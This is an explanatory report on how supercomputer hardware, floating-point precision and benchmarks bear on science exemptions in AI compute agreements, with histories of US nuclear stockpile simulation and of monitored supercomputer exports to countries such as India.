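# AI accelerators in scientific supercomputers and nuclear stockpile simulation

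## Supercomputers, accelerators and number formats

A modern supercomputer can run a climate model, train a neural network and simulate a nuclear warhead on the same chips. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has run a global atmosphere model for E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate-modelling project. *ORBIT-2* (2025) describes a neural network, also trained on Frontier, that sharpens rainfall maps from a 28-kilometre grid to a 7-kilometre one. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, exists mainly to simulate ageing nuclear weapons so that the United States does not have to resume underground tests, according to officials in Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). LLNL (2025) reported that El Capitan has also run a tsunami forecasting system and an AI workflow that predicts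 the shapes of proteins. Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, which makes the chips in both machines, said in Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) that El Capitan and the systems that train AI use "basically the same building blocks".

The overlap between scientific and AI computing makes it harder to draft a compute agreement, which is a proposed or actual agreement between states that limits or monitors the computing used for AI. A science exemption frees scientific computing from some or all of these limits or monitoring. If the exemption is narrow, the agreement restricts weather forecasting, drug research and stockpile work, and states that depend on these may refuse to sign. A wide exemption could let a state train AI on machines it has declared scientific. How well drafters can avoid both problems depends a good deal on how much scientific and AI computing differ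 inside the machine.

### The parts of a supercomputer

A supercomputer consists of many computers, called nodes, and a fast network that lets them work on one problem. Large machines often have thousands of nodes. Every node has at least one central processing unit (CPU), a general-purpose processor that runs the operating system. In most of the largest machines, the nodes also have accelerators, which are chips that do many arithmetic operations at once and work alongside or inside a CPU. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images.

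According to LLNL's hardware guide for El Capitan, each node has four AMD MI300A chips. Each chip has 24 CPU cores, six GPU sections and 128 gigabytes of memory that the CPU and GPU can both read. The chip can read that memory at up to 5.3 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second. The whole node can send only 0.1 terabytes per second into the network, about 1/200 of the combined rate at which its four chips can read their own memory. Programmers therefore work hard to keep data close to the chip that will need it.

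Accelerators also contain matrix units. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and a matrix unit multiplies two small matrices and adds the product to a third. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, calls its version a tensor core. Matrix units usually calculate faster than the rest of the chip because a single instruction performs many multiplications and additions. On the MI300A they double the peak rate for 64-bit numbers, from 61.3 to 122.6 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Using shorter numbers increases speed far more. *Multiword and multimodular algorithms for emulating high accuracy with low precision* (Mary, 2025) lists rates for Nvidia's 2025 Blackwell chips of 40 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, 2,250 trillion on 16-bit and 4,500 trillion on 8-bit.

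### Simulation, training and inference

A physical simulation divides space into a grid of cells and stores a few quantities for each cell, such as pressure, temperature and velocity. The program uses the equations of physics to calculate how each quantity changes over a short time step, based on the current values in that cell and its neighbours, and often repeats this many thousands of times. The E3SM model on Frontier has a grid spacing of 3.25 kilometres, 128 vertical layers and 16 variables. Covering the Earth at that spacing takes roughly 48 million columns, so the program updates about 100 billion numbers at every step. On 8,192 nodes, the model's atmosphere component ran at slightly more than one simulated year per day. Weapons simulations use the same method with different materials and equations.

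Some simulations compute each cell's next value directly. Others have to solve a huge system of linear equations at every step, with one or more unknowns per cell. Each equation links a cell only to its neighbours, so the matrix of coefficients is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero. In a dense matrix, most entries are not zero.

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and applies a simple function to the result. During training, a program feeds examples through the network, measures the error in the output, calculates how each weight contributed to that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Training a large model repeats these steps over enormous amounts of data. Inference uses the finished network, with its weights fixed, to answer a question or make a forecast. Most of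 the arithmetic in both training and inference is dense matrix multiplication.

A chip's practical speed depends on how often it can reuse each number it fetches from memory. At 5.3 terabytes per second, an MI300A can load about 660 billion 64-bit numbers each second, and it would have to perform about 185 operations on each to keep its matrix units busy. Multiplying two dense matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes 2 billion operations on 2 million numbers, or 1,000 operations per number, which is more than enough. Multiplying a sparse matrix by a list of values takes only two operations for each number in the matrix, one multiplication and one addition. About 99 percent of the chip's peak arithmetic capacity then goes unused, and only faster memory would help.

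Training mostly needs fast matrix units, and many simulations mostly need fast memory, but the two overlap considerably. Simulations in chemistry and materials science often multiply dense matrices. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, the chip must read the model's weights again for each new word and performs only about two operations per weight, a ratio of arithmetic to memory access as low as in sparse-matrix calculations. Companies reduce this problem by serving many users in one batch, but memory speed remains a selling point of AI chips. A rule that identified scientific machines by their fast memory would therefore also classify much AI hardware as scientific.

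### How computers store and round numbers

The two kinds of work differ more in precision. Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, the binary counterpart of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the fraction bits give the digits after a leading 1. For example, 1,000 is +1.953125 × 2⁹. Extra exponent bits widen the range of numbers the format can hold, while extra fraction bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring numbers. With *f* fraction bits, the gap between neighbouring numbers from 512 to 1,024 is 2⁹⁻ᶠ.

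The table lists the common formats, with bit counts and rounding errors from Mary. FP64, also called double precision, is the traditional standard for simulation. Formats of 16 bits or fewer count as low precision and are the standard for AI. FP8 has two variants, named for their numbers of exponent and fraction bits.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest relative rounding error | Gap near 1,000 |
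|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 | 11 | 52 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00006 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.4% | 4 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6% | out of range |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 12.5% | 128 |

Suppose a simulated parcel of air starts at a pressure of 1,000 hectopascals, about the pressure at sea level, and gains 0.0001 hectopascals in each of ten thousand steps. The correct final pressure is 1,001, which FP64 gives to many decimal places. In FP32, the gap between neighbouring numbers near 1,000 is about 0.000061, so the computer rounds each gain to two gaps, or 0.000122. The pressure ends at about 1,001.22, a rise 22 percent too large. In FP16, the gap is 0.5, so 1,000.0001 rounds back to 1,000 at every step and the pressure never changes, however long the program runs.

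Low precision also causes errors in subtraction. Wind depends on the difference in pressure between neighbouring places. If two cells stand at 1,000.3 and 1,000.1, FP16 stores them as 1,000.5 and 1,000, and the difference comes out as 0.5 instead of 0.2. Each step of a simulation starts from the result of the last, so these errors build up, and in a turbulent fluid they also grow. The physical equations usually determine one right answer, and later steps don't correct a result that drifts away from it. Some simulations can still use less than FP64, and certain weather models run well in FP32. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) write in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that simulations generally need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data, while machine learning gets the results it needs at 32 bits and increasingly below.

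Training tolerates more rounding error because it is already noisy. Each weight update is computed from a small random sample of the data, and the sampling error is usually larger than the rounding error. Later updates also correct earlier ones, because the program measures the network's error again each time. Training also doesn't have to find one particular set of weights, since many sets would predict about equally well.

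But a tiny change to a much larger weight can vanish in FP16, as the gain in pressure did, so developers commonly keep a master copy of the weights in FP32. Matrix units such as tensor cores can protect long sums in a similar way, by multiplying numbers in low precision and adding the products in FP32. According to Mary, the worst-case error of a sum of *n* products is *n* × *u* with low precision throughout, where *u* is the rounding error of the low-precision format. With FP32 addition, the bound is 2*u* + *nv*, where *v* is the rounding error of FP32. For a thousand products in FP16, this reduces the bound from 49 percent to about 0.1 percent.

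Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. If an FP32 program adds the ten thousand small gains together before adding their total to 1,000, it gets very nearly 1,001 instead of 1,001.22. On a parallel machine, the order can vary from run to run. In *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, Dongarra and Heroux (2013) expected that future machines would often fail to repeat a calculation bit for bit, even on the same processors. An inspector who reran a declared computation to check it would have to allow for such differences.

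### What the benchmarks measure

Supercomputer operators compare their machines by running standard test problems. The best known is High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves one large dense system of linear equations in FP64. For *n* unknowns this takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, most of them in matrix multiplication, and the score is that count divided by the time. The TOP500 project uses HPL for its twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* bars solvers that work in lower precision and then refine the answer, as well as software that emulates floating-point arithmetic with integers. A high score therefore shows that a machine can do true FP64 arithmetic quickly when it accesses data in a regular pattern.

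A system's HPL score is a weaker guide to how fast a simulation will run. Dongarra introduced the original Linpack benchmark, yet by 2013 he and Heroux warned that designing a system to score well on HPL could lead to the wrong choices for real applications. *Scaling El Capitan* (Hill, 2025) reports figures that support this warning. From Sierra, Livermore's previous flagship, to El Capitan, the HPL rate per chip rose by a factor of 7.1 and the measured memory speed by a factor of 4.2. A fluid-mixing calculation ran about 3.9 times faster per node, close to the gain in memory speed, while a fusion code sped up by a factor of only 2.35.

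Dongarra and Heroux proposed the High Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) to complement HPL. It solves a sparse system by repeated approximation, which involves the scattered memory access and frequent communication between nodes found in many simulations. Machines score much lower on HPCG than on HPL, and El Capitan reaches only about 1 percent of its HPL rate. A high HPCG score shows that a machine has fast memory and a fast network, but it does not measure speed in low precision. It also does not prove that the machine was designed for science, because AI chips have fast memory too.

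HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark, solves a dense linear system, as HPL does, but allows most of the calculation to be done in low precision before the answer is corrected to FP64 accuracy. The score is HPL's operation count divided by the total time, so it looks like an FP64 rate even though most of the operations used 16-bit numbers. Lockwood, in *HPL MxP*, objects that the correction takes almost no time on large runs, so the benchmark measures little more than matrix-unit speed. The test matrices are also easier to solve than HPL's. Switching from FP16 to FP8 roughly doubled the score for the same problem and final accuracy, and Lockwood attributes the current 16-bit minimum to entries that used FP8. A high score is good evidence that the hardware is suited to AI, but it does not show that a given simulation could use that hardware.

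The scores below are in petaflop/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) and come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) and *HPCG* (2026), both published in June. According to TOP500 (2026), the ten leading systems on HPL were the same in November.

| Machine | Processors | HPL | HPCG | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | CPUs only | 2,198 | 22.0 | 7,920 |
| El Capitan (US) | AMD combined CPU-GPU chips | 1,809 | 17.4 | 16,700 |
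| Frontier (US) | CPUs and AMD GPUs | 1,353 | 14.1 | 11,400 |
| Aurora (US) | CPUs and Intel GPUs | 1,012 | 5.6 | 11,600 |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | CPUs and Nvidia B200 GPUs | 135 | 3.8 | about 3,300 |

The speedup from HPL to HPL-MxP gives some indication of the type of chip a machine uses. LineShine, which has no accelerators, is 3.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP, El Capitan 9.2 times, and CHIE-4, which the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank built from Nvidia's AI chips, 24.4 times. HPCG distinguishes the chips less well. CHIE-4 keeps 2.8 percent of its HPL rate on that test, nearly three times El Capitan's share, because its chips pair fast memory with comparatively little FP64 arithmetic. None of these scores depends on whether the machine is normally used for AI or for scientific work such as weather forecasting. *SAKURAONE* (2026), for example, reports 0.4 petaflop/s on HPCG and 340 on HPL-MxP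 for a cluster whose single tenant was developing large language models.

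## Simulation replaces nuclear tests, 1992 to 2007

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992. It had carried out 1,054 tests since 1945, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The Soviet Union had paused its own tests a year earlier, and Russia then asked the United States to do the same. Members of both parties in Congress introduced legislation to halt US tests, and President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed it in October 1992, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019). The Senate had passed its version 68 to 26, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*. The legislation ordered a nine-month pause, allowed up to 15 tests of existing weapons after that, and ended testing from October 1996. President Bill Clinton extended the pause in 1993, and the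 15 tests never took place.

Under the law, the ban lapses if a foreign state tests after September 1996, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so. Later presidents have kept the moratorium as policy, so it depends on each administration's confidence that the weapons still work.

Until 1992 that confidence came largely from tests, the only experiments that showed a whole weapon working at full scale. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009), a history that Livermore commissioned, lists the problems that followed. The weapons would stay in service much longer than their designers had planned. Factories could no longer make some replacement parts exactly like the originals. Some designs were so compact that they had little margin for change.

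Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program in November 1993 to keep nuclear weapons reliable without nuclear tests, mainly through laboratory experiments, inspection of ageing weapons, and computing. The founding law, now the U.S. Code section *Stockpile stewardship program*, called for better simulation of their "detonation". Congress changed that word to "performance over time" in 2009.

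In August 1995, President Clinton backed a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small, in his *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (Clinton 1995). The Independent reported that he had overruled the Pentagon, which wanted to allow tests with yields of up to 500 tonnes of TNT. Clinton said the energy secretary and the directors of the weapons laboratories had assured him that stewardship could maintain the deterrent without tests. He tied the stewardship program to a new yearly certification of the stockpile. If the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a critical weapon, he was prepared to use the treaty's withdrawal clause and resume testing. US support for a test ban therefore depended on certification, which relied heavily on computing.

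The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. The Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, after a debate partly about whether the United States could maintain its weapons without testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. As of August 2025, nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty for it to enter into force had not done so, including the United States, China and Russia.

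### The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative

The Department of Energy and its Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories jointly ran the computing part of stewardship, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI). In September 1994, Vic Reis, who headed the department's weapons programs, told computer makers that they had ten years. If simulation was not good enough by then, he said, the country would need to return to testing, which would probably not be an option. The deadline reflected the age of the weapons and the approaching retirement of most of the scientists who had worked on real tests. Those scientists were the best judges of whether a simulation properly reproduced the old test data.

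Two Livermore scientists, Randy Christensen and Charlie McMillan, estimated in 1994 how fast a computer the program would need. Simulating one stage of a weapon's explosion in two dimensions took 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP, then a standard supercomputer. They expected a third dimension to multiply the time by 1,000, and replacing adjustable factors with fuller physics to multiply it by another 100, for a total of 50 million hours. To finish in 100 hours, the laboratories would need the equivalent of 500,000 Crays at 333 million FLOP/s each, or 167 trillion FLOP/s (teraflop/s). ASCI's managers allowed for more efficient software and set the target at 100 teraflop/s, about 7,000 times the speed of Livermore's best machine.

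Larzelere reports that ASCI's budget rose from $85 million in 1996 to $747 million in 2001 and came to more than $5.2 billion over the first decade. About 15 percent of the money went to computers and over 80 percent to people, many of whom wrote programs for a new kind of machine. The laboratories had relied on Cray's specialised processors, but ASCI linked thousands of ordinary microprocessors, which the personal computer market had made cheap. From then on, the speed of weapons computers depended largely on chips that manufacturers had developed for other customers.

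The table lists the main machines in their final configurations, with speeds in teraflop/s from Larzelere. ASCI Red became the first computer to pass 1 teraflop/s on HPL in December 1996, before its delivery to Sandia.

| Machine | Laboratory | Installed | Maker | Peak | HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1997 | Intel | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Blue Mountain | Los Alamos | 1998 | SGI | 3.1 | 1.6 |
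| Blue Pacific | Livermore | 1999 | IBM | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| White | Livermore | 2000 | IBM | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| Q | Los Alamos | 2002 | HP | 20.5 | 13.9 |
| Red Storm | Sandia | 2005 | Cray | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| Purple | Livermore | 2005 | IBM | 92.8 | 75.8 |
| BlueGene/L | Livermore | 2005 | IBM | 367.0 | 280.6 |

None of these machines had accelerators. BlueGene/L passed the target easily, but its many small processors were better suited to studying materials than to running whole-weapon codes, which must send more data across the machine. The laboratories had already completed their first three-dimensional simulation of a full weapon explosion in September 2002. Other nuclear states also wanted such computers, and US officials worried about sales to Russian weapons laboratories.

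### What a stockpile simulation computes

Public laboratory documents describe the physics only in general terms. A thermonuclear weapon has engineering parts that ensure it detonates only when intended, a primary that produces the first nuclear explosion, and a secondary that the primary's energy ignites. The simulation computes several physical processes in each cell of its grid.

Under high enough pressure even solid metal flows, so the codes treat it much like a fluid. They track the mass, momentum and energy in each cell of a grid, and whatever leaves one cell enters its neighbours. The codes get the pressure from an equation of state, a formula or table that gives the pressure for each material at a given density and temperature, because the conservation of mass, momentum and energy doesn't determine it.

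Experiments supply some entries in such tables, and the code interpolates between them. Before 1992, scientists often inferred material properties from full nuclear tests. ASCI tried to calculate more of them from the behaviour of atoms. In 2005, for instance, Los Alamos researchers used BlueGene/L to simulate a shock wave passing through a cube of 160 billion copper atoms.

At very high temperatures, radiation carries much of the energy. Matter absorbs it in one place and emits it in another. A full calculation has to track how much radiation of each energy travels in each direction through each cell. With 100 directions and 50 energy bands, a billion cells hold 5 trillion unknowns. Codes often use an approximation called diffusion, which takes less computation because it ignores the separate directions and treats radiation as spreading the way heat does. Neutrons require a similar calculation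 because they travel between cells and cause nuclear reactions that release energy and change the material's composition.

All these processes affect one another. A typical code handles them in turn within each time step:

1. It moves the material according to the current pressures and updates each cell's density and temperature.
2. It calculates how radiation and heat flow between cells and how much energy the material gains or loses.
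3. It follows the neutrons and adds the energy from nuclear reactions.
4. It looks up the new pressures in the equation of state and starts the next step.

If the steps are too long, each process works from outdated values of the others. Before ASCI, the laboratories often simulated the parts of a weapon separately and passed the results of one program to the next. This caused errors, which they corrected with test data. Without new tests, they wanted one program to simulate the whole weapon.

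Hill gives timings for an El Capitan simulation of a fusion capsule, a tiny fuel pellet used in laboratory experiments. Radiation diffusion took 96 of the 110 seconds, heat conduction 9 and fluid motion 3. Codes usually calculate diffusion by solving a sparse system of equations at every step. If weapons codes divide their time similarly, their performance would depend mainly on memory speed, and they would gain little from matrix units.

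### Why the codes used double precision

Rounding errors build up in stockpile codes, as in any long simulation. If a million rounding errors were all in the same direction, they could add up to 6 percent in FP32, but only to one part in ten billion in FP64.

Sparse systems make the problem worse because solving them can magnify small errors in the data. A system's condition number measures how large this effect can be. At a condition number of 100 million, an FP32 rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ can grow to 600 percent of the answer, while FP64 still gives about eight correct digits. In diffusion problems, halving the grid spacing can quadruple the condition number, so a finer grid may need higher precision as well as more calculations.

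The laboratories also had to explain surprising results. Christensen and McMillan argued that below a certain resolution nobody could tell whether an odd result came from errors in the calculation, such as rounding or a coarse grid, or from physics the code had left out. FP64 made rounding an unlikely cause in most cases. The speed penalty was small at the time, because the processors in ASCI's machines ran FP32 at most about twice as fast as FP64.

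### The cost of a finer grid

Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. It also roughly doubles the number of time steps, because many methods become unstable if a pressure wave crosses more than about one cell per step. The run therefore takes about 16 times as much computation, and a grid ten times finer takes about 10,000 times as much. Some methods for radiation allow longer steps but need more arithmetic in each.

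Even large increases in speed therefore bring only modest gains in detail. The 7,000-fold increase that ASCI planned would make a grid about nine times finer if the laboratories used it all for resolution. El Capitan's HPL score is about 6,400 times BlueGene/L's, which would also allow a grid about nine times finer. According to Hill, the largest fluid-mixing run that fitted on Sierra, El Capitan's predecessor, had 97.5 billion cells, and several codes have since run with more than a trillion on El Capitan. A trillion cells make the grid only a little over twice as fine in each direction.

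Stockpile simulation has no obvious point at which it has enough computing power. The laboratories reached their 100-teraflop/s target in 2005 and kept buying faster machines. If a compute agreement exempted whatever stockpile work required, the exempt capacity could keep growing.

### Checking the results without a test

The laboratories distinguish between verification, which is checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which is checking that those equations describe the real world. To verify a code, scientists run it on simple problems with known answers, confirm that energy and mass stay constant where they should, and check that errors shrink at the expected rate as the grid gets finer. They also compare its results with those of other codes. Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's weapons work, since secrecy rules out most outside reviewers.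 Agreement between two codes is weaker evidence when both use the same material data or approximations, because they can share an error.

Scientists validate the codes mainly against the archive of more than 1,000 tests, checking that each code reproduces what instruments recorded at the time. Christensen recalled in 2004 that scientists used to adjust numerical "knobs" in the older codes until the results matched. A code with enough knobs can fit an old test for the wrong reasons and then give wrong results for a weapon with aged or replaced parts. The stronger check is to fix the settings first and then predict the results of a test that wasn't used to choose them.

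New experiments cover conditions that the archive does not. Scientists fire shock waves through samples, take X-ray pictures of imploding objects and use lasers to produce extreme temperatures. At the Nevada test site they also run subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 of these between 1992 and August 2025. Each experiment tests part of the physics but not a complete working weapon, so the laboratories still depend on simulation to combine the parts.

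Scientists also have to estimate how wrong the combined result might be. Some of a code's inputs, such as the strength of an aged metal, are not known exactly, so scientists run the simulation many times with different plausible values and see how widely the results vary. They can then compare this uncertainty with the weapon's margin, which is the gap between its expected performance and the point at which it would fail. A margin several times larger than the uncertainty is reassuring, but if the two are about equal, a weapon that is expected to work might still fail.

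Such sets of runs take a lot of computing time. Trying a low, a middle and a high value for each of ten inputs, in every combination, takes 59,049 runs. Random sampling needs far fewer, but halving the statistical error takes about four times as many. Hill lists large sets of runs, better physics and finer grids as the three main reasons why the weapons program needs machines like El Capitan. Even a large set of runs may not reveal an error that all the runs share, such as a physical process that the code leaves out.

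### The dispute over simulation and the test ban

Supporters of stewardship argued that simulation, together with experiments and inspection, made a test ban tolerable. Bruce Goodwin, who directed Livermore's nuclear weapons work, said in 2005 that ASCI had brought new scientific understanding of how the weapons worked. Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz defends the moratorium in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz* and notes that of the nine nuclear-armed countries, only North Korea has tested since 1998.

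Laboratory leaders had been less sure at the start. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director when ASCI began, later said he had been "very skeptical". Sandia's director, Paul Robinson, told Congress in 1996 that scientists still did not understand the physical principles behind some aspects of nuclear explosive design. A report by the Republican congressman Floyd Spence used this testimony to question whether a computer could model such processes at all. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* argued that no country could maintain a reliable stockpile without tests, and that Clinton's decision therefore amounted to unilateral nuclear disarmament.

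That forecast has not come true. The laboratories have kept certifying the stockpile, and Reis counted some 113 certifications without a test by 2009. But certification is a judgment by experts, and the laboratories have not checked it with a full test since 1992. The certifications show that the laboratories remained confident, which is weaker evidence than successful predictions would be.

Other critics feared the opposite, that simulation would work well enough for the laboratories to design new weapons despite a test ban. They had some grounds for this fear. The National Academies described ASCI's goal as simulating both new weapons designs and the effects of ageing. The 1993 law listed weapons design among the skills that stewardship should preserve, and in 2017 Congress ordered a design competition for a new missile warhead.

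The same equations apply to old and new warheads, so a code written for one can simulate the other. Confidence in the results depends largely on how closely a design resembles weapons that the United States has tested. An aged warhead usually remains close to a tested design. A new one may differ more, although designers can compensate with larger margins. Simulation can therefore support some new designs, but not all with equal confidence.

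### The debate since 2024

In August 2024, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the Energy Department's nuclear weapons program, said the United States had no technical reason to test. The same year, a former official of the first Trump administration argued for testing new weapons to stay ahead of China and Russia. Opponents replied that the United States has far more test data and better computers than either country, so a return to testing would mainly help its rivals catch up. Losey's *Experts* (2025) cites specialists who made much the same argument.

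In autumn 2025 President Donald Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that Trump gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clarify whether the order meant nuclear explosions.

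Since then, the fear that simulation would serve new designs has become more credible. A September 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which appears in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), reports that the Trump administration has reversed earlier prohibitions on pursuing new warheads. It also describes a fusion plant under construction in New Mexico that will expose weapons parts to conditions like those of a nuclear blast. Such experiments are meant to help show, without resuming explosive tests, that new designs will work. A science exemption that covered stockpile simulation could therefore also cover the design of new warheads, which other parties to a compute agreement might find much harder to accept than the upkeep of old ones.

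## Supercomputers sold for weather and research under conditions, 1984 to 2007

Simulation helps in designing nuclear weapons as well as maintaining them, so the US government wanted to keep fast computers away from foreign weapons designers. Foreign weather services and universities wanted the same machines. From the 1980s the United States and Japan, the two main manufacturing countries, sold supercomputers to some of them on condition that they use the machines only for approved civilian work. Parties to a compute agreement with a science exemption would face much the same problem of checking what a general-purpose machine was doing.

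### Who could buy, and on what conditions

The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate supercomputer sales to other countries, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The agreement supplemented CoCom, through which Western states had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc since 1949. A 1991 White House statement by press secretary Marlin Fitzwater defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Countries that raised proliferation concerns, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had to accept strict safeguards, and the two governments consulted each other before every sale to them. The restrictions also covered foreign visitors to the supplier countries. By August 1985, Japan had denied three dozen visa applications to keep citizens of Communist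 countries away from its supercomputers, according to the State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985).

In January 1996 the US Commerce Department sorted all countries into four tiers. The table gives the limits in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996).

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed an individual licence |
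|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | Never |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | India, China, Russia, Pakistan | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons users, above 7,000 for everyone else |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | For nearly all computers, and officials generally refused |

The same rule lists 36 safeguards that officials could attach to a licence. Many controlled who used the machine. The exporter kept representatives at the site or within easy reach. Under their guidance, security staff watched the computer around the clock, opened all accounts, read the usage logs daily and could stop a program mid-run to inspect its output. Citizens of Tier 4 countries could not use the machine, and nobody could run work on their behalf. The operator needed US permission to connect the machine to computers outside the centre. The exporter also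 did all the maintenance and controlled the spare parts, so the buyer depended on it long after delivery.

Other safeguards dealt with what the machine calculated. Users wrote and tested programs in a development mode, where the staff could limit their computing resources. They could use the full machine only in a production mode, where they could not alter the program. The security staff and the exporter's representatives first had to certify that the program served the approved purpose. The operating system recorded how each production job behaved, so that inspectors could build a statistical profile of the program. The licence also capped monthly processor time. An independent consultant audited the site every quarter at the buyer's expense. US officials could also inspect the site at short notice at least once a year and read the source code.

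Certifying a program took some expertise, since weather and weapons codes both calculate how material moves through a grid. The Bureau of Export Administration usually asked less of banks, insurers and airline reservation systems if the computer did only "non-scientific and non-technical" work, so scientific users faced closer monitoring than commercial ones. A university also had to set up a group of experts from its departments to review every project and report any run that used more resources than expected.

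US officials disagreed about whether such monitoring could work at a university. When Cray Research, the leading American maker of supercomputers, wanted to sell a machine to Israeli universities, one official objected that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. Cray expected wide access to help, because a bomb designer would not want to reveal data and software over an open network. The Energy Department eventually supported the Cray sale but opposed the sale of smaller in-house computers, because it thought secret weapons work would be harder to detect on them.

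### The Cray for India's monsoon forecasts

India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the summer monsoon. Such a machine could produce an accurate ten-day forecast in five hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. Less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, so over six of the ten days had passed before the forecast was ready. US officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, would use it for its own weapons.

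Negotiators argued about safeguards for a year. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, but India rejected both demands as an infringement of its sovereignty. By December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped them, but the two countries still had to agree on a model. India asked for the Cray XMP-24, which had two processors. In October 1987 the United States agreed to sell the single-processor XMP-14 for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Until then Cray had sold that model only to US allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company.

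The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987) records an Indian minister telling parliament that the XMP-14 met the country's needs and used the same type of processor as the two-processor model. The United States had therefore limited how much computing power India got, but not the technology. A program that could use two processors would take about twice as long on one, so the limit would delay a weapons calculation but not prevent it.

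India signed the contract on 5 May 1988 (Rajya Sabha, 1988) and installed the machine at its medium-range weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that the United States prohibited space and nuclear research on it and kept it under direct US security until 1994. The final terms seem to have been stricter than the reported concessions of 1986.

In May 1992 the Times of India reported that aeronautical engineers had tried to use the weather computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, but had failed to get access. Indian newspapers complained of American highhandedness. Cray cited the same reports as proof that the safeguards worked, according to Auerbach (1993), reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*. The incident shows that the safeguards could stop people who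 asked openly. It is weaker evidence that they could stop disguised work, although such work is fairly easy to notice at a forecasting centre, which has one main task and runs much the same programs every day.

A second sale failed. Cray had built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, which The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998) describes as a key missile research site. US agencies argued for two years over how to keep the machine from being diverted to weapons work, and one proposal would have placed Cray staff at the institute. India withdrew in December 1992. By March 1993 Cray had found no other buyer for the machine, whose technology was 11 years old, and was using it to test replacement parts.

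### India builds its own machines

India had meanwhile set aside $10 million, the price of that Cray, to develop its own supercomputers. Within three years its engineers had built the Param by linking as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had given up, and that its low price of $350,000 had attracted two research institutes in Russia. India's main nuclear research centre and a defence research body also built machines, because the United States had barred the use of the Cray for their work.

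The Indian machines were harder to use than their peak speeds suggested. An engineer who had helped move the weather centre's forecasting program to the Param, and had since joined Cray's parent company, said the program "did not give exact results" and ran unreliably. The head of the Param project replied that the program had been written for the Cray and that the Param had still met the benchmarks. Martin and Raghuram reported in 1996 that both the weather centre and the nuclear research centre planned to buy new Crays. Two years later *Export Controls*, testimony by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), still judged the computers of Russia, China and India to be limited.

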